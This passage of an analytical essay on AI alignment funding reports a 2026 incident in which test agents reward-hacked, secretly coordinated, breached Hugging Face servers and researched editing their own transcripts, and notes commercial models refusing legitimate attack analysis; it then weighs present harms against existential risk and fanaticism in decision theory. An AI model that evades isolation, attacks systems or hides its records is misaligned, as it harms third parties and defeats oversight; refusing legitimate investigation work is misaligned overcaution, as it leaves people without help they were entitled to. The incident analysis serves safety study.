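In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that none of its models had produced a correct answer to 198 of them. OpenAI ran many copies of its models as separate agents, each with its own task, and meant to keep them apart from each other and off the internet. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate anyway, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

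The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. These figures come from OpenAI's technical report, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents also got into systems belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own network.

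Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the clean-up, which began before the company knew whose agents had attacked it. Its staff worked around the clock, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, hired outside investigators and reported the attack to the police. They found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models. OpenAI paused some training of its next models and still had its largest planned run on hold in late August. It called the cost significant but didn't give a figure.

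The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their answers would be scored. METR found that within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but that they expected the scoring software to reject any answer they had got by cheating. OpenAI's scoring software made no such check, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

OpenAI says reward hacking was a primary cause of the incident. It reviewed a training run that helped produce the main model involved and found that agents had increasingly probed parts of the system that were out of bounds. Some were rewarded for it, so the training may have reinforced this behaviour. Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic's models breached three organisations, according to *Anthropic says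 Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026).

OpenAI could then test fixes against a real failure. It found that adding the instructions and controls used in the public version of ChatGPT could cut the rate at which its model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. It also ran its current monitoring software, which reads a model's written reasoning, on the records from July, and says the software would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach.

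Both results are OpenAI's own, and METR did not set out to confirm them. OpenAI had also improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident, so the monitor was checking for behaviour that OpenAI had already seen. Even so, nobody working to prevent a future catastrophe can make such a before-and-after comparison.

### Which harms alignment research could prevent

The Hugging Face attack was clearly a failure of alignment, since nobody at OpenAI intended it. Wan's case is harder to classify, because ChatGPT gave her the plan she asked for. But she also wanted to stay alive, and OpenAI presumably did not intend its product to talk patients out of their medicine. A well-aligned chatbot would have weighed those aims against her request.

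Companies and victims may disagree about whether the system failed. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes the lawsuit that Matt and Maria Raine filed in 2025 after their 16-year-old son died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed his "misuse" of the product, among other things. If a chatbot encourages a distressed teenager's self-destructive thoughts, "misuse" seems the wrong word, since he was not trying to use it to hurt anyone else and the danger came from its replies.

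The word fits better when a user wants help to harm someone. In another suit, James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him. Prosecutors had charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case for lack of evidence. Here the developer and the user want different things, and researchers can train a model to follow the developer's rules and refuse. Such safeguards can also block legitimate work. When Hugging Face's staff gave records of the attack to leading commercial models for analysis, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The staff had to use an openly available Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on their own machines.

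Biased data causes harm in another way. A hiring program may mark down women's applications because it has accurately learned from the decisions of past managers who did the same. Researchers can measure and reduce the gap between men's and women's scores, and this work could count as alignment. But someone must still decide which gaps are unfair, and the best decision may be to stop using the program. Many ethics researchers, as Roytburg and Miller describe them, therefore study the institution that uses a system as much as the system itself. Safety researchers sometimes object that calls for "justice" are too vague for an engineer to act on.

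Other harms come from systems that work exactly as their owners want. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, cite a study in which online posts for writing and coding jobs fell by 21 percent after ChatGPT appeared, and posts for image-making jobs fell by 17 percent after image generators did. They argue that AI safety should cover such losses because the field ultimately aims for AI that benefits people. Perhaps it should, but most of what they recommend, such as support for displaced workers and payment to the artists whose work trains the models, is up to legislators. Better alignment might even make things worse for copywriters, since a more reliable system is a better substitute for them.

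Business decisions also played a part in the two cases that look most like alignment failures. OpenAI still offered GPT-4o in January 2026, five months after it released GPT-5. It ran the July tests without the monitoring it already used on many of its training runs. According to Axios, a security tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and led staff to the agents' improvised message board, but the staff decided the test did not need to stop. An internal team had noticed the message board a month earlier.

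OpenAI could have prevented much of the damage with tools it already had, which weakens the case for more research as the answer to present harms. Those tools came from earlier research, but a funder who wants fewer incidents next year might do better to pay for inspectors or stronger liability laws than for another paper on reward hacking.

### The crowding-out dispute

Many critics go further and say that research and warnings about extinction cause harm by drawing money and attention away from people whom AI is hurting now. In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, responded in a statement published by the Distributed AI Research Institute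 (DAIR). They objected that the letter focused on imagined digital minds and ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power. They wanted rules requiring those companies to be open about their systems and accountable for them.

*Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) collects similar reactions to this letter and to a later statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The computer scientist Mark Riedl pointed out that research funding and attention are limited. Joanna Bryson, who studies AI and its regulation, suspected the signatories of trying to slow or misdirect the European Union's AI Act.

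The most developed version of this argument comes from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that work on present accountability and work on long-term safety could inform each other. They think this becomes impossible once one side multiplies a small probability of catastrophe by the number of people in all future generations, because no present harm can outweigh the result. They also think this reasoning suits AI companies, which can look responsible by funding research on superintelligence. Studying that risk doesn't threaten a company's profits, they argue, because the profits would be lost only if AI escaped control and left nobody alive to care about them.

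Their objection to multiplication is fair when applied to the small-probability rationale. It has much less force against someone who fears a catastrophe within decades and counts only people now living, because that person measures extinction and a wrongful death on the same scale.

Loi and colleagues argue that money has moved, citing the $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a large foundation with roots in effective altruism, gave to AI safety research. They also mention a fellow it placed with Senator Martin Heinrich, who went on to help lead the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that people worried about extinction have money and access. To show that they crowded out work on current harms, Loi and colleagues would need to know what would have happened otherwise. Without a concern about superintelligence, the foundation might have spent the money on malaria nets rather than on audits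 of hiring software.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar position from a forecast rather than an ethical objection. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because companies, laws and habits change slowly. That would give people time to keep control by familiar means such as audits and fail-safes. Inequality, job losses and damage to democracy would then matter more than a rogue superintelligence. They also worry that if governments confined powerful AI to a few companies to prevent a catastrophe, they would concentrate power and might leave everyone else less able to cope when something went wrong. However, this objection applies to restrictions, and research into why models cheat doesn't require any.

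Researchers have tested the crowding-out claim directly only for public opinion. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a fourth read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

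If talk of extinction distracts people, those who read about it should rate immediate harms lower. The changes were as follows:

| Effect of reading about existential risk on ratings of… | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12* |
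| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The asterisks mark results that were not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. The only result that suggests distraction is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance. Study 3 did not replicate it. Judging by the reported p-value, Study 3's result has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so a true fall of 0.42 in that experiment is unlikely. Study 2's participants were half British and rated fewer statements, which might explain some of the difference. In all conditions of Study 3, participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

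This is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people dismiss discrimination or job losses. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which is too strong. A participant can rate both dangers at nine out of ten, but a ministry that spends a million dollars on one has a million less for the other. In the earlier studies, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank the risks and to say whether they would sign a petition or support policies on AI. Those questions come closer to a real choice, but the article bases its test of distraction on the ratings. Five headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage, or of a lobbyist's meeting with a senator. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More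 Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

In Roytburg and Miller's sample of conference papers, which gives a rough measure of research effort, 2,959 dealt only with ethics and 2,874 only with safety, so safety research had not displaced ethics research. However, the balance depends partly on which conferences they chose, and paper counts don't measure salaries or computing power.

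There is less evidence on laws. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes a House of Lords report that called fears for human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. So at least some legislators have heard the critics, but we don't know whether they would otherwise have neglected present harms.

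Campaigners have a different reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public action. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. This finding can help campaigners gain public support, but it doesn't tell a funder which research to pay for, because the danger that moves people most may not be the greatest one.

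### Whether the fixes will last

Some people who fear a catastrophe would welcome research on today's failures because they expect the lessons to carry over. Reward hacking supports that expectation. OpenAI illustrates its account of the Hugging Face attack with a picture of the old boat-racing game in which a simple program circled for points and never finished the course. A researcher who took that program seriously in 2016 was working on a problem that later led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Today's systems are also weak enough that people usually survive the systems' mistakes and can study them.

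But the fact that a problem persisted doesn't show that solutions to it kept working. OpenAI says it had invested significantly in finding and patching reward hacks, and that the hacks became more complex as its models improved. Patches for earlier hacks may not prevent the more complex ones.

Monitoring has a related weakness, since it depends on honest records. METR reports that agents researched how to edit or delete the transcripts of their own work. In about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined, agents had made one command look like another in some places. This was all on a small scale, and METR could find it because the agents discussed it openly in their written reasoning. A more capable system might leave no such evidence. Even with this evidence, METR's three investigators had so much to read that they gave a large share of the work to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable".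 While investigating one of the five problems of 2016, they faced a practical case of another, scalable oversight.

OpenAI's hundredfold improvement also looks less reassuring when many agents are running. If it had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, seven would have remained, and it took only one agent to set up the main message board that the others joined. The real reduction could have been larger, since the attackers drew each other in and a smaller group would have recruited fewer others. Seven agents of today's ability might do little harm, but a low failure rate would not be enough for a system that could do irreversible damage on its first attempt.

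Work that explains a failure therefore seems more likely to stay useful than work that blocks it. OpenAI now rewards its models for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping. If researchers can find out when this becomes a general habit, and when a model does it only in situations like those in training, they will also understand something about later systems. A new filter for ChatGPT may prevent more harm this year, but researchers may learn much less from it.

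### Joining the two agendas

Sætra and Danaher think the two camps could use ordinary risk management, which companies already apply to very different kinds of danger. An executive at a chemical company might worry about a spill next week while a colleague worries that the business will be obsolete in thirty years. A competent board would plan for both, in proportion to each risk, rather than ask which of them is right.

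For AI, they propose charting each danger by its likelihood and impact. They tentatively put bias and discrimination at very high likelihood and lower impact, and runaway AI that kills everyone at low likelihood and very high impact. Governments can then tolerate a risk, reduce it, pass it to someone else (through insurance, for example) or end the activity that causes it. They can take the risk of extinction seriously and still decide to tolerate it for now.

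The chart would at least require people to state what they disagree about. But it can't settle the disagreement, because much of it is about how likely extinction is, and two people who agree on the chart may still divide a budget differently. It would help to consider, as risk managers do, how much further anyone could improve control over each risk. This is close to asking how much difference work on that risk would make, and present harms have an advantage on this measure.

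Sætra and Danaher also admit that some critics would refuse to talk to the other side. Bender has said that people worried about extinction are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms, and Gebru has linked their outlook to eugenics. Someone who sees the other side's ideology as the danger will not want to help that side fill in a chart. In such cases, Sætra and Danaher expect at most a truce in which both sides support particular measures, such as audits of algorithms or a ban on military uses of AI.

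Roytburg and Miller would rather start with shared research. Ethics researchers want a bank to explain why its software refused a loan, and safety researchers want to inspect a model that may be deceiving them. Both need ways to find out how a system reached its output. Such cooperation now depends on very few people. In Roytburg and Miller's sample, 5 percent of the papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the two groups.

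The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions the division between present harms and existential risk. In *Two types of AI existential risk* (2025), she contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken a society's institutions until a shock it would once have survived causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Manipulation, surveillance, insecure computer systems and economic disruption could each contribute. In an example from Loi and colleagues, human rights violations erode democracy, governments lose the ability to cooperate, and they then fail to deal with some other threat to humanity's survival.

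If Kasirzadeh is right, concern about existential risk can be a reason to work on present harms. She would still need to show which harms weaken society irreparably, since many injustices have been terrible for their victims without bringing civilisation closer to collapse. Estimating the probability of each step from a present harm to collapse is at least as hard as estimating the chance of an AI takeover. Several of the harms she lists, especially surveillance, also come from systems that do just what their owners want, so a funder persuaded by her argument might well move money from alignment research to courts, newspapers and election monitoring.

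## Small probabilities of very large outcomes

Most of the calculations so far included only people alive today. The small-probability rationale also includes everyone who could live after them, so it starts with an estimate of how many future people there could be.

### How large the future could be

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumed that it has about 10¹³ stars and that an advanced civilisation could support an average of 10 billion people per star, or 10²³ people at a time. If each of them lives for a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster means more than 10 trillion fewer people ever live. If minds can run on computers, the loss is about 10²⁹ lives a second.

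Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though the preceding argument seems to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could spend a billion years among the stars, it would lose 1 percent of that time by arriving 10 million years late. Raising the chance of arriving at all by one percentage point is worth as much as avoiding that delay. Since nobody could realistically speed up or delay the journey by more than decades, even a slight effect on existential risk outweighs any effect on timing.

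Bostrom assumes that future lives would be worth living, and that a life counts for no less because it comes later or because many other people are also happy. He thinks his conclusion would still hold if he weakened the last two assumptions somewhat.

He later made a similar case without leaving Earth. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he supposed that the planet stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. If each lives for a century, 10¹⁶ people are still to come. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or one in 100 million, is then worth

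10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives.

That is 100 million lives, roughly the population of Vietnam, in return for a change in risk far too small for anyone to detect.

### What a hundred dollars could buy

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) applies this reasoning to spending on AI safety. The paper defends strong longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter more than any others.

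Most effects of today's actions fade, but proponents of this argument say some could still matter in a million years because certain conditions last once the world falls into them. Extinction is one, and rule by a superintelligent AI might be another, because the AI could copy itself indefinitely and put down any rebellion. The universe might still fill with conscious beings under such an AI, many of them perhaps AIs themselves, but how well their lives went would depend on the ruling AI's goals. A small push towards better goals before the AI takes control could therefore have effects that never fade.

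Their calculation uses three inputs, each meant as a cautious minimum:

- The expected number of future beings is 10²⁴.
- The chance that AI causes a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction this century is 0.1 percent.
- A billion dollars of well-chosen spending would remove 1 percent of that risk.

The billion dollars therefore lowers the risk by one in 100,000. A hundred dollars is a ten-millionth of the sum and lowers the risk by one in a trillion, so it saves the equivalent of

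10⁻¹² × 10²⁴ = 10¹² lives.

The same hundred dollars spent on bednets against malaria saves 0.025 lives, at about $4,000 a life.

Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of 10²⁴ expected future people is much lower than some of their scenarios would justify. Even a 0.01 percent chance that humanity fills the Milky Way adds 10³² to the expected number. But they don't want the argument to depend entirely on such speculative scenarios, so they also try two lower figures.

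| Expected future beings | An assumption that would give this number | Lives saved per $100 of AI safety spending |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Their main estimate | 1 trillion |
| 10¹⁸ | A one-in-a-billion chance of settling the solar system, and no digital minds | 1 million |
| 10¹⁴ | Humanity stays on Earth for a million years, with 10 billion lives a century | 100 |

Even on the lowest estimate, AI safety is 4,000 times as good as bednets. For bednets to be better, Greaves and MacAskill have to combine that estimate with an AI risk of only 0.001 percent and assume that a billion dollars would remove only 0.001 percent of that risk. A hundred dollars spent on AI safety then saves 0.001 lives. Neither low figure would be enough alone. They call the combination unreasonable, though they accept that others will disagree and that they have no hard evidence for their own inputs.

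If the money mainly helped an AI company build dangerous systems sooner, however, multiplying by 10²⁴ would magnify the damage just as much.

Greaves and MacAskill then argue that people ought to act on such figures, at least when doing so requires little personal sacrifice and violates no one's rights. A donor who switches from one charity to another meets both conditions. Because of these conditions, their view does not require some of the extreme sacrifices that Shulman and Thornley feared a longtermist government would demand.

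### Pascal's mugging

The most common complaint about this reasoning is that it would let anyone talk you into anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was among the first to call for alignment research, described this problem in 2007. He imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if you refuse, to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are shorthand for enormous numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with about 7.6 trillion 3s in it. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

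The stranger may be less likely to be telling the truth the more people he threatens, but this justifies refusing him only if the probability falls as fast as the number rises. It is hard to say why it would. One standard method gives higher probabilities to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. The number 3↑↑↑↑3 takes only six symbols to write, so the threat loses some probability for its complexity, but far too little to offset its size, and the expected value still favours paying.

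Bostrom turned the story into a dialogue in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet in exchange for a reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger keeps raising the reward until the deal is a good bet even at the tiny probability Pascal assigns to receiving it, and Pascal gives him the wallet.

Yudkowsky denies that concern about AI is a case of Pascal's mugging. He has said that he invented the term to illustrate a fallacy, and that people worried about existential risk should not argue from small probabilities of large effects. His first reason is that some ways of reducing the risk have at least a moderate chance of working, so nobody needs to fund the long shots. His second is that people who say the probability doesn't matter, because the stakes are so high, no longer have to offer evidence or answer objections. Whether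 alignment research has a moderate chance of working depends on the research itself, not on arguments about Pascal's mugging.

There is also a simpler reason not to pay the mugger. If you think vast payoffs are possible, other uses of five dollars are more likely to produce one than giving the money to a stranger with no evidence for his powers. But the underlying problem remains, because you would still have to devote your money to whichever remote possibility had the largest expected payoff.

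Greaves and MacAskill are less sure than Yudkowsky that the probabilities are large enough to avoid the worry about fanaticism. They think the probabilities are large enough for society as a whole. A one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe is ten times the one-in-a-million risk of dying on a 500-mile drive, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a seat belt for that. But on the same figures, a person who gives $10,000 has only a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that people rarely base ordinary decisions on odds like that.

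### A thousand good trades

Following expected value is easy to justify when people face many similar gambles. An insurer that prices thousands of policies by expected value will almost certainly make money. This justification does not apply to a donor whose gift has a one-in-ten-billion chance of making a difference, because she could give every day of her life and still almost certainly make none. The best defence of following expected value in such cases is that the alternatives are worse.

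Beckstead and Thomas (2024), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, begin with a deathbed. God gives you a ticket that you can hand to the reaper in exchange for more life. Suppose that it is good for one happy year, for certain, and that someone offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years with a 99 percent chance of working. That seems a good trade. The next ticket is worth a hundred years and works 99 percent as often as the last, so its chance is 98.01 percent. If the first trade was sensible, this one seems sensible too. After a thousand such trades, you hold a ticket for 10¹⁰⁰⁰ years, and the chance that it works is

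0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000043,

or about 0.004 percent. You will almost certainly die that night.

Each trade multiplied the expected number of years by 9.9, so someone who follows expected value would accept them all. They would also swap the first ticket directly for the last. Anyone who finds that absurd has to reject some step in the reasoning, but Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value such gambles has at least one of three unattractive features.

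Under a reckless theory, one should accept the final ticket. The theory ranks even a tiny chance of a large enough gain above any certain good, which philosophers usually call fanaticism.

On a timid theory, you refuse one of the trades. At some point in the sequence, you would keep your ticket even if the next one were almost as likely to work, no matter how many extra years it offered. If a large enough prize could always persuade you to trade, the sequence could continue with larger prizes.

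The remaining option is to accept every trade but still prefer the first ticket to the last. This gives up transitivity, the principle that someone who ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water should also rank tea above water. A person with such preferences is easy to exploit. She might pay a little for each of the thousand trades, pay again to return to the first ticket, and start over with less money.

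Francis's *Summary: A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* gives everyday cases in which both timidity and recklessness look foolish. It would be timid to run out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a violent loan shark for a party because your lottery ticket might win. Most people avoid both mistakes without a theory, and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks they are entitled to. His *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) argues that decision theory fails when values are huge, and that we can put it aside without being irrational.

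He is right that nobody has to follow a formula to an absurd result. But the deathbed story needs no formula, only a thousand choices that each look reasonable, and a person who rejects decision theory still has to say which of them to refuse. A funder choosing between bednets and AI safety also needs to know how large a value has to be before the tool stops working.

### For and against fanaticism

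Hayden Wilkinson defends recklessness, one of the three options. Harris illustrates Wilkinson's view in *Summary: In defence of fanaticism* with a donor who has £1,500. Spending it on mosquito nets would very probably save a life. The donor could instead give it to a charity that hopes to simulate brains on computers so that worthwhile life can continue indefinitely, though this is probably physically impossible. A fanatic would fund the second project if it had the higher expected value.

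Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that avoiding fanaticism has consequences that are harder to accept than fanaticism itself. One is having to refuse attractive trades like those on the deathbed. Another is inconsistency between gambles that differ only in scale. You might choose a 99 percent chance of saving a hundred people over the certainty of saving one, but refuse the same gamble with both numbers of lives multiplied by the same enormous amount.

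You can avoid fanaticism by holding that additional good lives matter less when the world has already contained many. The strangest consequence is that how much you should risk for future people then depends on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt, although nothing you do can affect them. A donor choosing between two charities might have to research ancient Egypt first. She might even know that she would choose the first charity whatever she learned, yet prefer the second until she learned it.

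Jeffrey Russell, another philosopher, accepts that these results are odd but doubts that they support fanaticism. He points out that fanatics violate the same general principles. Take a game in which you toss a coin until it lands tails, and the prize starts at two lives saved and doubles with every head. The expected prize is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite. Suppose you have played but not yet seen the result. Whatever it turns out to be, the number will be finite, and you would give it up for a new game, even for a fee. So you know now that you will want to pay for a new game, and apparently you should pay at once. But a new game minus a fee is plainly worse than the same game without one. The fanatic therefore has to reject the idea that you should choose now as you know you would choose with more information, the very idea that the visit to the Egyptologist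 relied on.

Russell found that weaker versions of the principles do support fanaticism, but he thought every consistent view very strange. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, answers that the premises of the Egyptology argument can withstand these objections. Even if he is right, the coin game shows that the fanatic gives up some consistency too. The argument is therefore less one-sided than it looks, because both fanatics and their opponents have to account for strange results.

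Other philosophers, such as Bradley Monton, would avoid recklessness by treating very small probabilities as zero. This explains why you shouldn't pay the mugger, but somebody has to choose the cut-off. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, which would rule out even the billion-dollar programme in Greaves and MacAskill's example. A cut-off of one in a billion would allow the programme, which has a one-in-100,000 chance of success. But if 100,000 people funded it by giving $10,000 each, each person's chance of making the difference would be one in ten billion, which is below the cut-off. Each would be right to give nothing, even though the group would be right to fund the programme.

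Another option is to put a ceiling on value. Suppose the value of a world in which n people live good lives is 1 − 1/n². More people always make the world better, but its value never reaches 1, so no promise can be large enough to justify paying the mugger. Ten good lives have a value of 0.99. A 90 percent chance of any larger number, with a 10 percent chance of nobody, is worth at most 0.9, so ten people for certain would be better than a 90 percent chance of trillions. A formula that approached its ceiling more slowly would give sensible results for choices between ten and a trillion, but the same problem would arise with larger numbers.

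Someone who favours the ceiling can soften this by counting other things, such as the share of its potential that humanity achieves. Losing all of that potential would then be a very great loss but not an astronomical one, and lowering the risk by one in a trillion would be worth about a trillionth of what was at stake. This seems close to what many people believe about extinction. But if the formula also counts lives elsewhere, the value of saving humanity still depends on facts about distant places, because a universe already full of happy aliens would be near the ceiling without us.

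Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. They tentatively side with expected value, partly because psychologists have found that people handle very small probabilities badly. This finding gives us reason to distrust the feeling that a one-in-ten-billion chance is worth nothing. But it also counts against the estimates of such probabilities, because the people who make them are no better equipped than the rest of us.

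### When the estimate is only a guess

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the problem was the estimates, not expected value. He argued in 2011 that anyone judging a project should combine the estimate of how much good it does with what they already know about how much good projects usually do, and should give the estimate less weight the rougher it is.

In a simple version, the good done by different projects follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone estimates that a project does X units of good, and the error in the estimate has a standard deviation of s. By Bayes's theorem, the adjusted estimate is

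X ÷ (1 + s²).

If larger estimates are also less reliable, so that s is as large as X, then beyond a certain point you should expect less good as the estimate rises. An estimate of 1 shrinks to 0.5, one of 10 to about 0.1, and one of 1,000 to about 0.001.

A reply on LessWrong objected that such an adjustment depends on giving some events extremely low probabilities, and that nobody has good enough reasons to be so sure. The bell curve above, for example, gives a project ten standard deviations better than average a probability of less than one in 10²³. A different curve can give a very different result. Suppose instead that projects typically differ by factors of ten, so that the bell curve describes the number of zeros, with a standard deviation of one zero. Someone estimates that a project is a trillion times as good as the average one, or twelve zeros, with an error of three zeros. Dividing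 12 by 1 + 3² leaves 1.2 zeros, so after the adjustment the project is still about sixteen times as good as average.

Karnofsky answered that his starting assumption was about how much better one action is than another and did not make any particular event extremely unlikely. Someone who calculates that AI safety is trillions of times better than bednets may be right about the odds of an AI catastrophe but have overlooked the long-run effects of bednets. A child who survives malaria will affect other people, who will affect others, with some small chance of changing the far future. Greaves and MacAskill leave such indirect effects out of their figure for bednets. They are probably right to doubt that bednets are the best way to improve the far future, but a complete comparison would give a smaller ratio than theirs.

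Karnofsky was objecting to charities that offer a vast possible payoff but no strong case for their own effectiveness. He did not mean to rule out charities that work on existential risk. He and his critic agreed that a vast possible payoff neither disqualifies a project nor shows that it is a good one. Someone therefore still has to describe how a particular piece of alignment research would reduce the danger.

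### If every century is dangerous

Another objection applies even if one accepts expected value reasoning and counts future people in full. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who think humanity is in great danger have less reason to expect a vast future, because there probably won't be one if the danger continues.

He starts with a model from Toby Ord. Each century that humanity survives has a value v, every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and an action today can change only this century's risk. The value of reducing that risk follows in three steps:

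1. If humanity survives this century, it gets v now, a (1 − r) chance of another v in the next century, a (1 − r)² chance of another in the one after, and so on. The total is v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v/r.
2. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f lowers it from r to (1 − f)r. The chance of surviving the century therefore rises by f × r.
3. The value of the action is the extra chance of survival multiplied by what survival is worth: (f × r) × (v/r) = f × v.

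The level of risk cancels out, so removing a given fraction of this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. Suppose an action removes a tenth of it. If the risk is 20 percent a century, the action raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is a tenth of a century. If the risk is 0.2 percent a century, the chance rises by only 0.02 points, but survival is worth 500 centuries, so the gain is the same. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only v, the value of one century.

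If an action instead reduces the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less in a more dangerous world. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth 50 years when the risk is 0.2 percent a century, and six months when it is 20 percent.

A constant extinction risk of 20 percent a century would undermine the number of future lives that Greaves and MacAskill multiply by. Humanity could then expect to survive four more centuries, or about 40 billion lives at 10 billion a century. Their lowest estimate of 10¹⁴ lives would require humanity to survive 10,000 centuries on average, and so a long-run risk of about 0.01 percent a century.

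Thorstad's model greatly reduces their estimate of the lives saved by AI spending. They assume that a billion dollars lowers this century's risk by one in 100,000. If survival is worth five centuries, or 50 billion lives, that spending saves 500,000 lives in expectation, or 0.05 per hundred dollars. This is only twice as many as bednets save, whereas their main estimate was a trillion lives per hundred dollars.

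This calculation combines a total risk of 20 percent with an AI risk of only 0.1 percent, which may be too pessimistic. If AI accounts for 10 percentage points of the total and a billion dollars still removes 1 percent of the AI risk, a hundred dollars saves five lives, 200 times as many as the same amount spent on bednets. Alignment research could therefore remain an excellent use of money in Thorstad's model. But that conclusion would depend on how much risk a billion dollars removes, and a fifth of the benefit would come from the present century. Thorstad allows that some projects may be worth funding for the sake of people alive today.

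He also considers whether later centuries might be worth more than this one, because more people will live in them or because people's lives will be better. The table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, measured in centuries like the present one.

| How the value of a century grows | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
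| In proportion to time | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| With the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| With the cube of time | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

Growth might follow the cube of time if humanity spread through space in every direction at a steady speed. Even that gives a modest result when the risk is high. Exponential growth could make the value infinite, but Thorstad thinks it could not continue for long. If average income grew from $12,000 at 2.1 percent a year, it would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries.

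### Whether the danger will pass

People who believe both that the present risk is high and the future is vast usually expect the risk to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. If humanity gets through it, later centuries could be far safer.

Thorstad works out what this would add. Suppose that the dangerous period lasts N centuries, including this one, and that a safe future afterwards is worth S. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk now has an extra benefit of

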